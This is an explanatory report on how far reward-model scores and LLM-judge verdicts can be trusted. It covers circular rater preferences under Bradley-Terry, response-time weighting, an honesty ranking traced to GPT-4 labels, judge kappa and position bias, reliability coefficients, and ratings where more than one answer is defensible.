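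The failure is worst when the combined preferences run in a circle, as they did for the three raters who ranked the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If equal numbers of raters hold each ranking, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a condition that makes the problem easy to see. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences only if each answer has a positive number h such that the odds of preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their numbers. Here each set of odds is 2 to 1:

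h_A / h_B = 2, h_B / h_C = 2, h_C / h_A = 2

Multiplying the three left-hand sides gives 1, because everything cancels. Multiplying the right-hand sides gives 8. No such numbers exist.

If the data include each pair equally often, training gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. A developer would read this as a three-way tie, although every rater has a definite favorite. Agreement figures wouldn't reveal the mistake, because two randomly chosen raters agree on a pair with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%, the same as for a pair with an ordinary reward gap of 0.69. Separate rewards for each group would preserve all three rankings.

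#### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues also show that, in such cases, minimizing the loss finds the rewards whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it is compared in the data.

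The weights can decide the ranking. Suppose the three groups keep their circular preferences, but 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between each of the other pairs. The best-fitting rewards put A first, C second and B last. A is 0.56 ahead of B, which predicts that 64% of raters prefer A, close to the real 67%. But the rewards predict that only 43% prefer C to A, when 67% do. If 80% of the comparisons had been between B and C instead, the same preferences would have put B first, then A, then C. A developer who can't rule out circular preferences should therefore report how often it compared each pair.

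A reward model can also fit its data well for reasons that have little to do with people's judgments. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whenever the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong language model for the "good" answers and a weak one for the "bad". An answer's reward is then the logarithm of its probability under the good source divided by its probability under the bad source. If the good source writes an answer 6% of the time and the bad source 2% of the time, its reward is ln 3, or 1.10. The fit would be just as perfect if the "good" source differed only in writing longer answers.

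### How agreement relates to reward gaps

If two independent raters each prefer A with probability 0.75, they both choose A with probability 0.5625 and both choose B with probability 0.0625. They therefore agree 62.5% of the time. The same calculation connects any reward gap with a level of agreement:

| Chance of preferring A | Reward gap | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
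| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 98% |

Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in pairwise comparison data, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts it whenever two answers have similar scores. A dataset's overall agreement can't be converted into a typical score gap between answers, because it averages over easy and difficult pairs.

Filtering for agreement changes the rewards even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a dataset records only the majority choice of three raters. If 75% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, A has an 84% chance of being recorded as the winner, and the reward gap that training aims for rises from 1.10 to 1.69. If 90% would prefer A, the gap rises from 2.20 to 3.55. A developer who compares reward gaps between two datasets therefore needs to know how each team combined its raters' choices.

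A gap of 1.10 can also come from two different groups of people. All the raters might waver, each choosing A three times out of four, or three-quarters might always choose A and the rest always choose B. Both groups would produce the same split of choices in a single round, and so the same rewards. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because wavering raters would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time and firm ones would always repeat it.

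#### Learning how strong a preference is

Neither a rater's choice nor the percentage of raters who made it shows how strongly each person preferred that answer. If 75% of raters slightly prefer a chattier eczema answer and 25% strongly prefer the one with a safety warning, the chattier answer still gets the higher reward. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength of preferences from information such as how long each rater took to decide or how closely raters agreed. Earlier research found that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger.

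Response times are hard to compare between people, since one rater may read faster than another. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons whose response times should be comparable, for example by rater. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to reproduce that order, with larger reward gaps for faster choices. It uses only the order of the times, so one very slow response can't distort the result much.

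For example, a rater takes two seconds to prefer A to B and six seconds to prefer C to D. One reward model scores A 2 points above B and C 1 point above D, and another reverses these gaps. Both models have the same total Bradley-Terry loss over the two comparisons. ResponseRank's ranking formula gives the observed order a probability of 0.49 under the first model and 0.22 under the second, so training favors the one with the larger gap for the faster choice. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

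Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on simulated choices, where they knew the true value of every item. ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it. This advantage depended on informative response times, as a control with shuffled times confirmed. However, the simulation generated faster responses for stronger preferences, so it shows that the method can use such a signal, but not that real raters of AI answers provide one. A rater might decide quickly because one answer contains an obvious spelling mistake, or slowly because both are long. For language models, the team used agreement between raters as the signal instead, so those tests provide no evidence about response times either.

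The approach could give better grounds for treating reward units as equal. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of comparisons by strength fixes the underlying values up to a choice of unit and zero point. That is an interval scale in Stevens's terms. But the case for equal units is only as strong as the evidence that faster choices, or choices with more agreement, reflect stronger preferences.

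### Reward models trained on ratings

A reward model trained on ratings to minimize squared error predicts an answer's average rating, so its scores depend on the spacing between the numbers assigned to the rating categories. Changing the number assigned to the top category can change which answer scores higher, and a language model trained on those rewards would then learn to write different answers.

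A reward model trained on ratings avoids the problem of the missing zero point. It predicts scores on one scale, so a developer can compare a 3.6 for an eczema answer with a 3.2 for a travel plan if raters used the categories the same way for both topics. If the people who rated medical advice were a point stricter than those who rated travel plans, the model will learn to give medical answers lower scores.

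Outcome reward models, which developers use mostly for reasoning tasks, learn from labels that mark each solution as correct or incorrect. Lambert explains that they output a probability of correctness. That number has a meaning outside the ratings, because about 80% of solutions that score 0.8 should be correct. Lambert distinguishes these models from Bradley-Terry models trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero point, so a reward of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being correct.

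### Tracing one honesty score to its source

A name such as "honesty" on a reward model's output doesn't show where the score came from. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, provide a chain that a reader can follow. They wanted to know whether existing test questions could predict how honest a language model is, and they needed an honesty ranking to predict. It came about as follows:

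1. GPT-4 read answers and rated their honesty for the UltraFeedback dataset.
2. The developers of ArmoRM, a reward model with a separate output for each of several attributes, trained one output on UltraFeedback's honesty ratings.
3. Gutierrez and colleagues used that output to score the answers of 4,364 language models to IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that test whether models follow instructions.
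4. They ranked the models by these scores and treated the ranking as the correct one.

They then reweighted about 21,000 questions from other benchmarks so that the total score would reproduce the ranking. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, which they had kept out of the training data, the weighted total put 77.4% of pairs in the same order as ArmoRM's honesty output, compared with 55.9% without the new weights. This is good evidence that test questions can predict ArmoRM's output, but no step compared a model's answer with what that model believed.

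Readers can easily lose track of who produced the labels. Gutierrez and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as containing "GPT-4 human preferences", but GPT-4 gave the honesty ratings, and a reader who saw only the final ranking might assume that people had judged the models. The team also repeated the analysis with another honesty reward model, but it too was trained on UltraFeedback, so agreement between the two wouldn't be independent evidence about honesty.

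Better labels would solve only part of the problem. A reward model computes its score from only the prompt and the answer, so it gives a lie and an honest mistake the same reward if their wording is the same. It could distinguish them only if its input also included evidence of what the answering model believed, such as its answers when it had no reason to lie.

### How closely automated judges agree with people

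Automated judges don't need training on ratings, because a developer can prompt a language model to score or compare answers. But developers usually decide whether to trust a judge by how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges this way in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three sets of comparisons. MT-Bench has experts' preferences between answers, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench has pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer.

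On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts ranged from 79 to 85%, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap, which was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, to chance agreement.

Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48. The experts could prefer either answer or call a tie. If they used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be about one-third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to bring kappa down to 0.48. More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. The team left out the pairs that experts had called ties when it calculated raw agreement, but apparently kept them for kappa.

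An invented example produces a gap of the right size. Out of 100 pairs, experts prefer the first answer in 40, prefer the second in 40 and call 20 ties. The judge matches them on 34 of each 40 but never calls a tie, and splits the 20 ties evenly between the two answers:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement without ties | 68/80 = 85% |
| Raw agreement with ties | 68/100 = 68% |
| Chance agreement with ties | 40% |
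| Kappa with ties | (0.68 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.47 |

Ties account for 17 points of the 38-point gap between raw agreement and kappa, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 21. On RewardBench, which has no ties and two equally common labels, the gap averaged only about 10 points. For example, GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of the labels and had a kappa of 0.88, as expected when chance agreement is 50%. A developer should therefore calculate raw agreement and kappa from the same pairs, and report separately how the judge handles ties.

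#### Agreeing with preferences and finding correct answers

The comparison between MT-Bench and JudgeBench says more about validity. Three generations of OpenAI models had almost the same kappa on the experts' preferences but very different ones on objective correctness:

| Judge | Kappa with preferences (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correctness (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
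| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |

A developer who looked only at agreement with people would have missed nearly all of this improvement. The experts' own disagreements may limit how high any judge can score on MT-Bench. The experts may also have sometimes preferred the worse answer, which would lower the scores of judges that chose the better one. Llama 3.3 70B shows the opposite pattern, with the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

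Agreement with people also can't reveal a bias that the judge shares with them. Norman and colleagues looked for one familiar bias, toward longer answers, and found correlations of at most about 0.01 between the judges' verdicts and the difference in length. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of length. They also limited or switched off the reasoning that some models do before answering, so the audit doesn't show how well those judges can perform.

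#### Repeating a biased verdict

Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts each time the team repeated the task, but they also favored answers because of their position. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always picked the first answer would give perfectly repeatable verdicts without reading either answer. High repeatability is also easier for these judges to achieve than for people, because the team ran them at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

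The size of the bias is less certain. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for answers in one position, after showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on only 18.9% of pairs when the order changed. Unless ties affect the figures, those changes could move the share by at most 9.5 points, so the reported bias of 0.192 is probably the difference between the two positions' shares, roughly 60% against 40%. The bias is substantial on either reading. On JudgeBench, where the comparisons were harder, the same judge changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs.

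A simple remedy for order effects is to show the judge every pair in both orders and treat a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. The audit also recommends repeating each judgment at least three times and testing judges on both preferences and correctness.

### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Some researchers evaluate automated judges with reliability coefficients from psychological testing, which can be calculated without knowing the correct verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how such a coefficient can look like a property of the judge when it depends mostly on the answers being judged.

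Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and Zhu controlled which points each answer contained, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. When an answer lacked a point, it often had a similar-sounding sentence in its place. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each point was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the points.

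The coefficient was KR-20, which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable than this one. KR-20 is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others. In this set, the average correlation between points was only 0.098. For ten items with that correlation, the usual formula for alpha gives about 0.52, regardless of who judges them.

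The near-identical figures were partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised KR-20. If the errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Zhu's simulations show more convincingly that KR-20 doesn't depend only on the judge's error rate. With that rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers were about equally complete to 0.68 when some contained nearly every point and others very few. A judge with 20% errors could have about the same KR-20 as one with 10% errors if the answers it graded varied more.

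Another statistic, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, estimates how often pass-or-fail decisions are right. With a pass mark of five points, the estimate was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for a perfect judge. The judge's real accuracy, measured against the correct verdicts, was 0.93. The estimate is still correct for what it measures, which is whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of checklist points. Changing the points affects even a perfect judge's decisions.

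With one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between judges, so no formula can separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers. Zhu recommends either comparing the verdicts with known correct ones or varying the wording of the judge's instructions. This comparison showed what the coefficients had not, that the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so a test that relied on it would pass too many answers. Zhu also suggests calculating any reliability figure for the correct verdicts, to show what a perfect judge would have scored.

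### When several ratings are defensible

Each point on Zhu's checklist was either present or absent, but when rating helpfulness or toxicity, one person may consider several ratings reasonable, depending on how they read the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing raters to pick one rating in such cases can make a good automated judge look bad.

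Suppose 100 people read a comment. For 30 of them only "toxic" is reasonable, for 40 only "not toxic" is, and the other 30 would accept either. If those 30 split evenly when they have to choose, "toxic" gets 45 votes and "not toxic" gets 55, so the usual procedure records "not toxic" as the correct label. But 60 people consider "toxic" reasonable, so a moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic would remove the comment.

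A judge could reproduce these people's mixture of views and still get the label wrong, because it outputs "toxic" whenever both ratings seem reasonable. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, since the same 45 to 55 split could come from 100 people with firm opinions. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover from forced choices which ratings people found reasonable, unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when both seem reasonable.

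One study compared eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with people on forced choices, where only one rating is allowed, performed up to 30% worse in use than judges chosen by comparing all the ratings that people and judges would accept. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second to last, although Mistral Small's decisions about which comments to remove matched people's best.

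These experiments show how large the problem could be, not how large it usually is. The judges gave their own sets of acceptable ratings, but the team simulated the human sets from existing forced choices by assuming how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other. The judges are also old now. Still, they differed considerably in how they resolved uncertain cases, and ordinary agreement figures do not separate such differences from mistakes.

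Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when two ratings seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" category. If the instructions don't cover this case, raters can mark every rating they would accept. A developer that already has ratings from raters who had to pick one option can collect both kinds of response on a small sample, then use that sample to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data.

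### Which measurement conditions the scores meet

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so its scores always put answers in a consistent order, even if the raters chose at random. Tests of whether preferences are circular, whether gaps between answers add up and whether double cancellation holds therefore have to use the raters' own choices, not the rewards. A judge that compares answers in pairs can give inconsistent verdicts, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, so a developer can usefully test those verdicts directly.

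Replacing a group of raters with one judge removes disagreement over severity only because the same judge's tendencies then affect every rating. The language models that rated hateful comments differed from people, and from one another, in how strictly they applied particular questions. A developer can't assume that another judge, or the same judge with a reworded prompt, would give the same comparisons. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change the models behind their services without announcing it, so even repeating the same test later may give different results.

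| Score | Follows a consistent rule | Represents raters' order | Has equal units | Holds for other raters or judges | Tracks the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from choices | Yes | Only if their combined choices contain no circles | In log-odds of preference, if the gaps add up | If new groups of raters produce the same gaps | Needs evidence from outside the choices |
| Reward learned from ratings | Yes | If raters broadly agree on the order | Only if the categories are evenly spaced | If raters are equally strict, or the developer corrects for severity | Needs evidence from outside the ratings |
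| Output of an outcome reward model | Yes | Doesn't apply, since the labels record correctness | In probability of being correct, if the predictions are accurate | Yes, where anyone can check the solution | For correctness, if it predicts results on new problems |
| Judge's choice between two answers | While the model and prompt stay the same | If it matches people's choices in both orders of presentation | No, since a choice gives only direction | If other judges and prompts give the same verdicts | If it picks the better answer where the correct choice is known |
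| Judge's rating of one answer | While the model and prompt stay the same | If its ratings put answers in the same order as people's | Only if the categories are evenly spaced | If other judges and prompts give the same comparisons | If ratings change when the attribute does and stay the same otherwise |
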